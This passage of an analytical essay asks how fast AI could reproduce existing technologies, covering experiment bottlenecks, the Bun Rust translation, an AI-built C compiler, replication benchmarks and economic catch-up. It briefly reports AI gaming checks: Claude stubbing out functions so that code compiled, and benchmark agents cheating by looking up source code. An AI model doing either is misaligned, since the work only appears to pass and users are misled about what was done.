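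They answer that thinking can also reduce the time spent waiting for experiments. An AI might find the answer in old data, think of a faster test, run many rough tests at once, or combine several questions in one test and separate the results afterwards.

Suppose a new chip plant differs from the original in 16 ways, one of which is ruining the chips, and each trial takes two months. Engineers who undo one difference at a time need eight or nine trials on average, or about 17 months. If they undo half of the remaining possible causes in each trial, they need four trials, or eight months. They can also run four trials at the same time, undoing a different set of eight differences in each. If they choose the sets so that each difference would produce its own pattern of successes and failures, they can identify the cause in two months.

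Human engineers already use methods like this, so an AI's advantage would come from applying them more consistently and to more possible causes. It would still face the two-month wait. The method also assumes that a single difference causes the fault. If the fault appears only when two differences occur together, undoing either one removes it, and the pattern may point to a third, harmless difference.

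Chipmakers have also found a faster test for how long a chip lasts. They run it hot, which speeds up many kinds of failure by a factor of about

exp[(E/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

Here the temperatures are in kelvins, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E measures how strongly the failure depends on temperature. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, a common value, then six weeks at 125°C are equivalent to about nine years at 55°C. If E is 0.3, they are equivalent to about nine months. Someone has to measure E for each kind of failure. Anyone copying a known technology can look it up for a familiar kind, but the inventor of a new material has to find it by experiment.

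Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest skipping the tests by building a device that works whichever of several guesses is right. They say the makers of the GPS satellites did this by programming two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory of relativity and one that didn't.

The history supports a weaker claim, that engineers can build a device before they know the right setting if they make it adjustable. A test satellite launched in 1977 carried a clock with a correction for relativity that engineers could switch on from the ground. They left it off for about 20 days, found that the clock ran at very nearly the rate the theory predicted, and then switched it on. A wrong guess wouldn't have ruined the satellite, but they still used a measurement to choose the setting. Similarly, someone copying a steelmaking process can buy an adjustable furnace without knowing the right temperature, but has to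 find it out before making good steel.

### Space probes, relativity and the genome

Yudkowsky and Soares compare software with space probes. Programmers experiment constantly because it takes little time or money, while people who build probes work much harder to get everything right before launch.

Engineers can sometimes get a new system to work without first testing it as a whole. In 2012, NASA landed the Curiosity rover on Mars by lowering it on cables from a rocket-powered platform, which nobody had done before. The engineers couldn't rehearse the whole landing on Earth, where the gravity and air are different, but it worked the first time.

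Sceptics sometimes ask for one example of a major physical technology that people developed without hands-on trials. Curiosity's landing system comes close, because its engineers never tested the complete system before the landing. They did test its parachute in a wind tunnel and fly its landing radar on aircraft.

The main mirror of the Hubble Space Telescope was designed correctly, but the contractor polished it to the wrong shape because a lens in the instrument that guided the work was 1.3 millimetres out of place. Other tests showed the error, but the staff trusted the faulty instrument. Astronauts had to fit corrective optics in 1993, three years after the launch. Nobody could have worked out from general knowledge of telescopes that the lens was misplaced, but the staff might have caught the mistake in time by reasoning better about the conflicting tests.

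Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of learning more from old data is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. The theory correctly accounted for a small shift in Mercury's orbit, about 43 arcseconds per century, that Newton's theory couldn't explain. They argue that this was enough for careful thinkers to accept the theory before 1919, when astronomers used an eclipse to measure how far the Sun bends starlight. In their view, the rule that only new observations count is a crutch for people prone to hindsight and cheating.

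*AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), by a theoretical physicist writing in Science 2.0, gives more weight to predictions of new results than to explanations of known ones, but grants that Einstein adjusted nothing to fit Mercury's orbit. One reason to favour new results is that a theorist who knows the answer can discard theories until one fits. Einstein knew the answer for Mercury, and in 1913 an earlier version of his theory had given only 18 arcseconds. But an AI could record every theory it tried and allow for the failures, so Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right that the rule of favouring new results is partly a remedy for human weaknesses.

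They also say that the theory waited eight years for a test on new data, but it waited less than four, since Einstein completed it in November 1915. The eight years are counted from 1911, when he published a figure for the bending of starlight that was half the right value. German astronomers went to Crimea to measure the bending at an eclipse in 1914, but the First World War broke out and Russia detained them. A good measurement would have shown that Einstein's figure was wrong. He found the right value by further reasoning, before anyone had measured it. The episode is evidence that very good reasoning can produce a wrong number and that further reasoning can correct it.

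Astronomers once blamed the shift in Mercury's orbit on an undiscovered planet. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that an AI trained to reduce its errors would have done the same, according to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*. HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who heads DeepMind, has proposed training an AI on human knowledge up to 1911 to see whether it comes up with general relativity.

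Reproducing a known technology doesn't depend on whether reasoning can replace experiment. Zahavy concedes that a language model could probably derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions, and an AI copying known work starts with the assumptions that others have found. The blogger titotal quotes and disputes a much stronger claim by Yudkowsky, that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. Copying doesn't require that ability, because the theory is already published.

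The Human Genome Project, which mapped human DNA, is the supplement's example of people removing bottlenecks. According to the supplement, people expected the project to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with better methods and equipment. The project saved 13 percent of the expected time and 10 percent of the budget, and the planners may have already counted on some improvement.

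Researchers had to read the human genome sequence from samples of DNA rather than deduce it. The version they finished in 2003 still lacked about 8 percent, which they filled in only in 2022, with machines that could read much longer stretches. The Human Genome Project still depended on measurement, but it shows that clever people can make measurement much faster, which would also help an AI reproducing known technologies.

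### What a photograph leaves out

An AI that had to play well on a worn pinball table it had seen only in a photograph would know the laws of motion, but not where the table is slightly warped or which bumper has gone soft. It could learn most of what it needed by filming balls rolled across the table from several directions, so it wouldn't need the thousands of games that a human beginner does. But it couldn't get that information from the photograph, however intelligent it was.

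Even very good measurements don't help for long if small differences grow quickly. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works this out for a ball bouncing between three round disks on an ideal table without friction. Two paths that start a tiny distance d apart strike a curved disk at slightly different points, so they leave at slightly different angles. If each disk has radius R and the gap between disks is L, the paths are at least (2L/R) × d apart when they reach the next disk. With R at 2 cm and L at 5 cm, the distance grows at least fivefold with each bounce:

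distance after N bounces ≥ 5^N × d

If d is a tenth of a millimetre, the distance is larger than a disk's radius by the fourth bounce, which makes the prediction useless. If d is the width of an atom, this happens by the twelfth bounce. So measuring a million times more precisely extends the prediction by only eight bounces.

Good pinball players do well anyway. Heninger notes that they avoid the disks, catch the ball on a flipper and aim for ramps where they can predict what it will do.

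Engineers also build reliable systems whose details they can't predict. A commenter on the forum post *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* quotes the engineer Eric Drexler on water in a pipe. The flow is turbulent and nobody can predict its details, yet the tap delivers water reliably. A known technology already works, so its design presumably avoids most problems that unpredictable details could cause, but an AI that changes the design while copying it can't count on that.

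Calculating how materials behave can require too much computation even when the system isn't chaotic. The most direct method stores a number for every possible arrangement of the electrons. On a coarse grid with ten points in each direction, one electron has 1,000 possible positions. The ten electrons in a water molecule have 1,000^10, or 10^30, possible arrangements. The 28 electrons in one sodium atom and one chlorine atom have 10^84, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

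Nobody does the calculation that way. Another commenter on the nanobots post points to density functional theory, which replaces the separate electrons with their overall density and often gives fairly accurate answers with far less computation. But in its common versions the computation still grows with the cube of the number of electrons, so a system ten times as large takes about 1,000 times as long. The accuracy also depends on which property is being calculated. For the band gap of silicon, the property that makes it a semiconductor, the simplest versions give about half the measured value.

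AIs may find much better approximations. Yudkowsky replied to the nanobots post that people had told him in 2008 that even a superintelligence couldn't predict how proteins fold. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 later made great progress on this problem. But AlphaFold learned from a large collection of protein structures that people had determined by experiment, so it is an example of getting more out of past experiments rather than doing without them.

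There may also be no shortcut, because even someone who knows all the rules of a system may have to work through every step to learn what it will do. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility. Running a process in the factory can then be faster than simulating it on a computer.

Drexler says that nobody calculates the strength of a particular grade of steel. Engineers look it up in a table, or they pull a sample until it breaks. For a known technology, an AI can often use the table, so it doesn't matter that it can't calculate the strength.

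### Skill without practice

An AI could have all the facts and still be bad at the work. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that most skills take practice, and that practice requires a supply of real problems. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. Reed expects an AI that improves itself inside a data centre to get better at its own tests without getting much better at anything else.

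Reed says that for most tasks the written record consists of descriptions and advice, and he compares learning from it to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. AI companies might reply that future AIs will learn far more from each example, but Reed answers that this doesn't help if there are no examples. He doesn't think simulation helps either, because an AI can't tell whether it is improving at a task it doesn't yet understand. Even in programming, he notes, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a well-known test.

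Reed's argument is weaker for known technologies than for new ones. Some of the information he considers missing is what buyers want, which can only be learned from a market. But someone copying a steel mill already knows that people want steel and which standards the steel has to meet. An AI can also catch its mistakes about a steel beam more easily than its mistakes about a business strategy, because it can load the beam and see whether it bends.

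The argument still applies to running the equipment. An AI might have read every manual about furnaces without having controlled one, and a simulator built from those manuals would lack anything they left out. Reed mentions that an AI company could build its own factories and have the workers wear cameras and motion sensors. That would be slow and expensive, but the AI could use what it learned in one factory when it started the next.

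### Why a circuit board can work the first time

*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* offers a better way to tell when trials are necessary. The post replies to Yudkowsky's scenario in which an AI orders some DNA online and soon has microscopic machines that copy themselves. It argues that this would take a long series of experiments in good laboratories, but concedes that people do build some complicated things correctly on the first attempt. For example, an experienced engineer can design a new circuit board, have it made and add the chips, and the board has a good chance of working.

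This is possible because the chips behave very predictably if the engineer uses them as specified. Each chip's data sheet gives its voltages, speeds and temperature limits. The manufacturer ran the experiments behind those numbers and normally tested the individual chip before selling it, so the engineer is relying on a great many trials that other people carried out. Nobody has made and measured the parts of a new kind of nanomachine, and the post argues that experiments on other things wouldn't supply the missing data.

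Testing individual parts matters because small chances of error add up. If a process has 1,000 steps and an AI has an independent 99.9 percent chance of getting each one right, the whole process works on the first try 37 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it works about once in 23,000 attempts.

Engineers can also allow for what they don't know. Drexler points out that aircraft wings stay on because designers make them stronger than they expect to need, even though no one understands the metal perfectly. Similarly, a beam designed to carry 1.5 times the planned load will still hold if its steel is 15 percent weaker than listed and the load is 20 percent heavier than planned (1.5 × 0.85 = 1.275, which is more than 1.2).

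Adding a large safety margin works for beams because extra strength does little harm. It doesn't work when too much can cause failure as well as too little. A chipmaker can't make etching safer by etching for twice as long, since that would remove material that has to stay. The chipmaker has to find the right amount of etching, which may depend on the machine.

A cement works or an ordinary steel mill is built mostly from catalogue parts such as motors, pumps and bearings, which makes it more like a circuit board than a nanomachine. A chip plant also buys its machines from suppliers, but each machine's effect on a wafer depends on all the other steps. If a catalogue part is no longer available, any substitute the copier designs is a new kind of part and needs testing.

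### Estimating one technology at a time

One attraction of Epoch AI's proposal to estimate one technology at a time is that people who disagree about reasoning in general might still agree about a particular industrial plant. Researchers might start by assuming that an AI can do any job a remote worker can and needs the computing power of one H100, a widely used AI chip. Or they might specify how many AIs there are, how fast they think and what equipment they control.

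One objection is that nobody knows what a superintelligence could do. Epoch AI suggests first considering what a billion AIs only as good as the best human experts could build. If they could build something within a few years, smarter AIs could too. If not, this exercise would at least show which further abilities the forecast depends on.

Another objection is that engineering on paper never works. Epoch AI replies that Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites in fixed positions above the equator about 19 years before they existed, though it admits that it picked successful examples. It knows of only one public example that includes assumptions about AI, Binder's design for a simple solar power system. Binder estimates that robots could double the system in weeks.

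As an example of such an estimate for a known technology, suppose that tuning a new chip plant takes human engineers six rounds, each with two months of running wafers and one month of analysis. These numbers are illustrative, but a chipmaker would know its own.

| Assumption about the AI | Rounds | Months |
|---|---|---|
| None (human engineers) | 6 | 18 |
| Analysis takes no time | 6 | 12 |
| It also learns twice as much from each round | 3 | 6 |
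| It also gets every setting right in advance | 1 | 2 |

Any AI that thinks fast enough gets the plant to the second row. Getting further depends on how much the AI learns from each round, and the two sides disagree about how much that is. Even in the last row, the AI has to run wafers once to confirm that the settings are right.

### Facts about one machine

Anyone copying a technology already knows that it is possible. Reasoning can do most of the search for a design if people have already measured the parts and materials. It can also fill some of the gaps in the record. For example, an AI that knew about inductance might have filled the gap about the wire in Collins's laser.

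Tuning depends partly on facts that can't be learned by reading, because nobody has written them down and some have only recently become true. For example, the thermometer in a particular furnace may read three degrees too high, or this month's ore may contain more phosphorus than last month's.

The AI can sometimes learn about its equipment and materials by measuring them instead of running a trial. Checking the thermometer against a better one and having the ore analysed is much quicker than making a batch of bad steel and working out why. The AI needs trials when it doesn't know what to measure, as happened to Intel's engineers with the cooling hose. Premise 4 is therefore plausible for a plant made of familiar parts in which people already know what matters, but doubtful for a chip plant unless the copier can closely duplicate an existing one.

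Reasoning is least able to replace experiment when checking whether products are reliable. Suppose an AI wants to be 95 percent sure that fewer than one in 1,000 of its products are faulty, and its test gives only a pass or a fail. It has to test about 3,000 products without a single failure, because if exactly one in 1,000 were faulty, all 3,000 would still pass about 5 percent of the time (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). A more intelligent AI with no other evidence would need just as many tests. It would need fewer if it measured how close each product came to failing, or if it had good reason to think its factory behaved like one whose products people had already tested.

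## What AI systems have reproduced so far

By 2026, AI systems had copied a good deal of software, repeated some published research and helped make a few physical things. These attempts are better evidence than arguments about what a superintelligence could do, but they are easy to misread because very different tasks can look the same in a headline. For example, rebuilding a program from its source code and a million tests is very different from rebuilding it from a manual.

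### A program translated in eleven days

Bun is a tool that runs programs written in JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in the programming language Zig and kept having to fix the kind of memory errors that another language, Rust, mostly catches automatically. In May 2026 he had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, which took 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) puts the cost at about $165,000 and thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

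Claude started with nearly everything useful for copying a program, including the complete source code, access to the original author, and a test suite with more than a million checks that worked in either language. Sumner first spent three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then tried the procedure on 3 of the 1,448 files. After that, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once, some writing code and others looking for mistakes in it.

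When the copies of Claude had finished writing the program, it didn't run. After some reorganisation, the compiler (the software that turns code into instructions for the machine) reported about 16,000 errors, which the copies divided among themselves and fixed. They then ran all or part of the test suite on 135 versions of the program over about six days. In the first two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. The last version passed every test on all six platforms that Sumner was testing.

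Claude still relied on trial and error. It made an enormous number of mistakes, but a computer found most of them quickly, often identifying the exact line, and trying again took very little effort.

The method depends on the quality of the tests. When Sumner asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced some troublesome functions with stand-ins that compiled but did nothing. He had to change the instructions to stop this.

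Even the million checks missed some faults. Sumner lists 19 things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line that checked for errors also did work the program needed. Zig ran that line in every build, but the Rust equivalent ran only in the developers' own version, so the fault appeared only in the version that users get. In another case, Claude left a placeholder number in the code, which cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Large projects hit the limit, which exposed an error that Claude had copied from the original.

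These faults in Bun resemble the cooling hose in Intel's factory, but finding and fixing them doesn't require scrapping a batch of wafers.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used one of its models before it was released. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, found the Rust version of Bun inside the copy of Anthropic's programming tool on his computer. This confirms that people are using the translation, but not Sumner's estimate of how long it would have taken by hand.

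### A compiler written from scratch

In Anthropic's other well-known case, the AI had less to start with. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how he had 16 copies of Claude write a new compiler for the language C in early 2026. They had an outline of what he wanted, collections of tests, and a copy of GCC, the standard free compiler, whose results they could compare with those of their own compiler, but no internet access. They produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000.

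Claude had presumably read about compilers, and the code of some, during its training. The case is therefore a good test of copying, though not of invention, because an AI rebuilding an industry would also have read whatever people published about it.

At first the work was easy to divide, since each copy of Claude could take a different failing test. The copies got stuck when they tried to compile the Linux operating system. It was one huge test, so they all hit the same fault, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's work.

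Carlini's solution was to have GCC compile most of the files and the new compiler the rest. If the result failed, the fault was in the files the new compiler had compiled, and giving some of them back to GCC narrowed it down. Halving the number of suspect files each time finds one faulty file among 1,024 in ten attempts. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler compiled two particular files in the same build, so the search had to cover such pairs as well.

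This was like testing each stage separately in the earlier five-stage example, and it was possible because a working original supplied all the other parts. A chipmaker could similarly send half-finished wafers to an established plant for the remaining steps, but it would need the plant's cooperation, whereas anyone can download GCC.

The finished compiler passes 99 percent of the tests in most of the test collections and can build a working Linux for three processor families. But the programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all its optimisations turned off. It also relies on GCC for one stage of starting up an ordinary PC, because the code it generates for that stage is over 60 kilobytes and the Linux limit is 32. Carlini tried hard to fix the remaining problems, but new features frequently broke old ones.

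*The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the rival compiler LLVM, reviewed the Claude compiler's code and was generally impressed. Lattner thinks rewriting and translating software are becoming jobs for AI. Even so, the compiler looks like the work of someone with little experience building compilers.

### Rebuilding a program from the outside

Copying a program is harder without its source code. Epoch AI and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, test AI systems on this task with a benchmark of 25 programs, ranging from small utilities to programming language interpreters. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, an agent (an AI that works through a long task using tools) must write a program that behaves exactly like the original. It can run the original as often as it likes but can't look inside it.

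The agent also gets the documentation and some of the tests, and can score its work against those tests at any time. Epoch AI holds back about a third of the tests so that an agent can't pass by memorising the answers. The copy must pass all of them to count as a success, and a program can have thousands.

When the benchmark came out in the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 56 percent, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Every model failed on the most complex programs. The leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30 percent, according to the benchmark's makers, quoted in the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026). Those models managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar.

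One of the programs, gotree, is a set of biology tools with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, but didn't strictly pass. Even the best copies failed one of the 2,001 tests, on a command that few people use.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) set nearly the same task, with far worse results. It gave nine models 200 programs to rebuild, again with the documentation and a copy they could run but not read. No model fully reproduced any of them. Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95 percent of the tests on 3 percent of the programs.

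The same model therefore did well on one benchmark and badly on the other, a few months apart. Program size doesn't explain the difference well, because about half of the programs in *ProgramBench* are smaller than gotree, though some are enormous. The amount of testing differed much more. In *ProgramBench* the agents see none of the tests and have to decide when they are finished. Opus 4.7 stopped after an average of 93 of its 1,000 allowed steps and spent about $4 per program. On gotree it could keep checking its score, and it spent about 60 times as much.

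The benchmarks also differ in their choice of programs, so this comparison can't show how much of the gap came from feedback. But a later study also suggests that feedback helps. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents on *ProgramBench* with teams in which a lead agent could delegate work. Teams did better but cost three to seven times as much. The extra money helped most when it was spent before coding began, on helper agents that ran the original program and reported how it behaved. A dollar spent this way bought about 1.6 times as much improvement as a dollar spent on help with writing or checking code.

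Finding out what the original does can also take fairly little skill. When a strong lead model gave this work to helpers running a much cheaper model, the team achieved nearly half the improvement of an all-strong team for about 14 percent of the extra cost. But when the cheaper helpers wrote the code, the team did worse than the lead working alone.

Samway and colleagues got a different result on Commit0, a benchmark that gives agents an outline of the program and its tests. Help with writing the code was the most useful there. The outline apparently removes much of the investigation, as a good process record does for a factory.

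Many of these programs may have been in the models' training data, because the originals are open source. Epoch AI says memorization doesn't seem to explain most of the results, since agents rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed on others they seemed to have memorized, but it can't rule out that memorization helped. Samway and colleagues suspect that agents now score close to the maximum on the small version of Commit0 because they were trained on its public libraries.

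When Yang and colleagues let four models use the internet, their reviewers flagged three of them for cheating on 20 to 36 percent of the programs, mostly by looking up the source code. Looking up the source code would be a sensible first step for someone who only wanted a working copy.

These benchmarks also use command-line programs, whose output is easy to compare. In *SWE-Recreation*, Ding and Xiao (2026) propose a harder test, in which an agent sees only the screen of a website or phone app and has to rebuild it. They say this ability remains largely untested.

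### Practice at copying software

AI companies also use this kind of copying to train their models. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes training exercises in which an AI has to replicate software that people built. The exercises are useful because a computer can mark them, so the AI can practise as often as its developers can afford.

A model that can rebuild a compiler may be good at copying technology in general, or just at copying software, because it has had so much practice. No comparable collection of training exercises exists for steel mills. Forethought says the skills models learn from this kind of training still seem to carry over to other tasks only to a limited extent.

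It leaves open the possibility that AI will move beyond software. It distinguishes a trained model from the method that trained it. A system that has learned chess plays Go badly, but the same method can be used to train systems for both games. If AI researchers, or AIs, find a method that needs far fewer examples, it could be applied to factory work as well. For each job, 1,000 people wearing cameras for four months could provide about 300 years of experience. The recordings would help with work that people already do somewhere, but they wouldn't show the faults specific to a new plant.

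### Repeating published research

A scientific paper is a less complete record than a program's source code. In 2025 OpenAI released *PaperBench*, which gives an agent a machine-learning paper and asks it to write the code and repeat the experiments without using the authors' code. Together with the papers' authors, OpenAI drew up 8,316 separate requirements for the 20 papers. In the main test, agents had up to 12 hours and one graphics chip, and the best scored 21 percent. People who had or were studying for machine-learning doctorates scored 41 percent on a few of the papers after 48 hours.

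That result is from early 2025 and is weak evidence of what current models can do. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark scores, lists a score of 78.2 on an easier version, in which code is graded only on whether it looks right, without being run. That score is second-hand and can't be compared with the earlier result, so it is at best a hint of how far agents have come.

*CORE-Bench*, from a group at Princeton, is much easier because it supplies the authors' code and data. The agent has to get the code running, often without instructions, and answer questions about the results. It can try again when something fails to install. In 2024 the best agent completed 21 percent of the hardest tasks. By December 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 was scoring 78 percent. The benchmark's makers raised this to 95 percent after checking the model's answers by hand and correcting the marking, and they declared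 the benchmark solved.

In research, as with software, agents have done far better with the original code than with only a description. The models and dates differ too much to say how large that advantage is.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a harder task. They took research questions from two unpublished AI papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers or have learned them in training. The agents did all the engineering themselves. The researchers who wrote the papers then judged the results and rejected both.

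Two papers are a small sample, and the agents' task was closer to invention than to reproduction. The engineering was the kind of programming that models are trained on extensively, and the agents could run their code as often as their budget allowed, but they had no test of whether the research was any good. Someone reproducing a known technology seldom has that problem, because the original shows what a good result looks like.

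### Rocket engines, processors and a robot laboratory

In June 2024 the Dubai company LEAP 71 fired a small rocket engine that its software, Noyron, had designed. The company says the design took less than two weeks and that the engine, printed in copper, worked on its first test. If so, Noyron designed a working engine without anyone having to test earlier versions of it.

The evidence is limited because LEAP 71 is reporting on its own product, and a firing of a few seconds shows that an engine works but not that it will last. People at the company also wrote physics and design rules into Noyron, rather than having it learn engineering by reading. Those rules drew on what rocket engineers had learned from decades of tests, so the engine, like the circuit board that works the first time, relied on earlier experiments.

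AI agents have also designed a processor. Verkor, an American start-up, reported in 2026 that its system turned a 219-word description into a complete layout for a simple processor in 12 hours. The system could test its design in simulation as often as needed. But nobody can manufacture the chip as designed, because the layout follows the rules of an imaginary manufacturing process that universities created for research.

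In an older case, a factory did make the AI-designed chip. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported in 2023 that a program had designed a processor in five hours from examples of inputs and correct outputs. The chip ran Linux at about the speed of an Intel chip from the early 1990s. The program did not have to tune the manufacturing process, because the manufacturer had done that years before.

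These cases are about design, but the robots of the A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, make materials. The laboratory mixes powders, heats them and uses X-rays to identify the product, and software chooses what to try next. In 2023 its creators reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Calculations had predicted these materials, but as far as the creators knew, nobody had made them before.

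The software started from recipes that resembled published ones, and these produced 35 of the 41 materials. It found recipes for the other six by learning from its own failures. The published record was therefore a great help, although only 37 percent of the 355 recipes tried produced the intended material.

Chemists including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop disputed the results in 2024. They argued that the automatic X-ray analysis was poor and that about two-thirds of the supposed successes were probably known materials whose atoms are arranged less regularly than those in the predicted ones. They concluded that the A-Lab hadn't discovered any new materials.

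This criticism matters less if the goal is to copy existing technology, because a robot that makes known materials from published recipes is doing that. The more serious problem is that the system apparently couldn't identify what it had made. If it records a failure as a success, it will learn from a false result and may base later attempts on it.

Published recipes may also be less informative than their number suggests. Wenhao Sun helped extract more than 67,000 of them from the scientific literature between 2016 and 2019. Sun and David (2025) conclude that models trained on this collection will have limited use in predicting how to make new materials. Chemists tend to work on similar materials in similar ways, and the extraction introduced errors, so the collection provides much less information than 67,000 independent experiments would. The most useful recipes were the unusual ones,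 which gave the researchers new ideas that they then tested in the laboratory.

Sun and David are writing about new materials. A copier has the recipe for any material already in the collection and can try it. But if Sun and David are right, a model trained on such recipes won't give the copier a reliable way to adjust a recipe that fails.

### Novices with an AI adviser

An AI without robots might still help people do physical work. Hong and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups and gave them a series of practical biology tasks. One group could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and the other could use only the internet.

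Only 5.2 percent of people with AI and 6.6 percent of those without it completed the core sequence of tasks. That is about four people and five people, too few to reliably show a difference in either direction. Using the results from all the tasks, the researchers then estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have helped substantially or not at all. They made this estimate after seeing the results, which is another reason for caution.

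The low completion rate in both groups is more informative about know-how than the difference between them. More than nine in ten participants didn't finish, even though they had access to a great deal of written knowledge and half could also consult an AI model trained on most of it.

The trial doesn't show that an AI would have failed in the participants' place. They were beginners, and the AI could advise them only on what they noticed and described. Newer models might give better advice, and an AI with its own cameras and robots wouldn't have to rely on a beginner's description.

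### Instant feedback and slow feedback

The clearest successes are in software, where feedback is almost instant. The A-Lab ran physical trials at nearly the same rate as Bun's software tests. It tried 355 recipes in 17 days, or about one every 70 minutes, while 135 versions of Bun were tested in six days, or about one an hour. A slow pace of trials therefore doesn't explain why physical copying went badly in the A-Lab's case.

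Those trials differed much more in how informative their results were. A full run of Bun's tests performs over a million exact checks and lists the ones that failed. An A-Lab trial produced an X-ray pattern whose interpretation experts could still dispute a year later. If feedback is fast but unreliable, an AI system reproducing a technology can continue with a wrong approach without detecting the error.

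By contrast, a single run at a new chip plant provides plenty of data, because engineers can measure its wafers very precisely and each wafer carries many chips. But if a run takes two months, 135 rounds in a row would take more than 22 years. Parallel runs would reduce the number of rounds but not the length of each one.

Software has two advantages besides fast feedback. A program's source code describes it completely, whereas no set of drawings fully describes a steel mill, and models have had far more practice with code than with anything else. These three advantages usually occur together, so we can't tell from the record so far how much each contributes. An AI company could separate them by giving agents a physical process with good sensors, complete records and quick trials, and checking whether they perform as well as they do with software.

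Claude's approach to Bun wouldn't suit a chip plant. It wrote the whole program before any of it ran and then cleared 16,000 errors, which was sensible because the errors cost almost nothing to fix. An AI starting up a chip plant would have to avoid most of its mistakes in advance, as the designers of space probes do. The successes with software are little evidence of how well current systems can do that. Opus 4.7 scored low on *ProgramBench* and stopped after using less than a tenth of the steps it was allowed, which suggests that current systems sometimes stop testing too soon.

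## How fast countries have grown by copying

In 1960, poor countries could choose among steel mills, power stations and looms that other countries had developed decades earlier. A few of these poor countries used such technologies to grow faster than any leading economy ever had, but most did not.

In 1915 the economist Thorstein Veblen argued that Germany had industrialised quickly because it adopted English techniques without the old equipment and habits that held English firms back. Alexander Gerschenkron, an economic historian, argued in 1952 that the further behind a country was, the more technology it could borrow, and that it could find substitutes for what it lacked. For example, German banks and the Russian state supplied capital that private investors had supplied in Britain.

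*Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (Abramovitz, 1986) explains why poorer countries can grow faster by how outdated their machinery is. Suppose the best technology improves by 2 percent a year. A leading country that replaces a 20-year-old machine gains 20 years of progress, which raises productivity by about 49 percent. If a poorer country's 20-year-old machine was already 30 years out of date when it was new, replacing it gains 50 years of progress, which raises productivity by about 169 percent. As the country modernises, it has fewer such machines left to replace, and its growth slows.

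But countries seldom fall behind by accident. Abramovitz uses the term *social capability* for the technical skills and the political, commercial and financial institutions that a country needs to use advanced technology. He thinks a country has the most potential for rapid growth when it is "technologically backward but socially advanced". He admits that "no one knows just what it means or how to measure it". This makes the theory hard to test, because someone can always explain a poor country's failure to catch up by saying that it lacked social capability.

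In *Asia's Next Giant* (1989), the economist Alice Amsden describes how South Korea industrialised by learning instead of inventing. Britain in the eighteenth century, and Germany and the United States a century later, had new products or processes to sell. Countries that began industrialising in the twentieth century had neither, so their firms competed through low wages, government support and gradual improvements in quality and efficiency. The shop floor mattered most because those improvements were made there. In her account, firms that borrowed a technology still had to do a lot of tuning and learning by doing.

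### A simple model of catch-up

A short formula captures the basic idea:

growth = frontier growth + β × ln(frontier income ÷ own income)

Income here means income per person, ln is the natural logarithm, and β (beta) measures how quickly the country closes the gap. A country at the frontier has no gap, so it grows at the frontier's rate.

Suppose the frontier grows by 2 percent a year, β is 3 percent, and a country starts with a tenth of the frontier's income. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so the country's growth starts at 2 + 3 × 2.3 = 8.9 percent a year.

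| Year | Income, relative to the frontier | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 8.9% |
| 10 | 18% | 7.1% |
| 20 | 28% | 5.8% |
| 30 | 39% | 4.8% |
| 40 | 50% | 4.1% |

The country takes 40 years to reach half the frontier's income. By then it is about 11 times as rich as when it started, because the frontier's income has also grown.

The result depends heavily on β. At 1 percent, growth would start at only 4.3 percent and the country would need 120 years. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, compared the growth of 142 countries between 2000 and 2010, allowing for how fast each had grown in the previous decade. Their estimate corresponds to a β of about 0.6 percent, at which the country would need 200 years. They also estimated that richer countries grew slightly faster than poorer ones in the 1990s.

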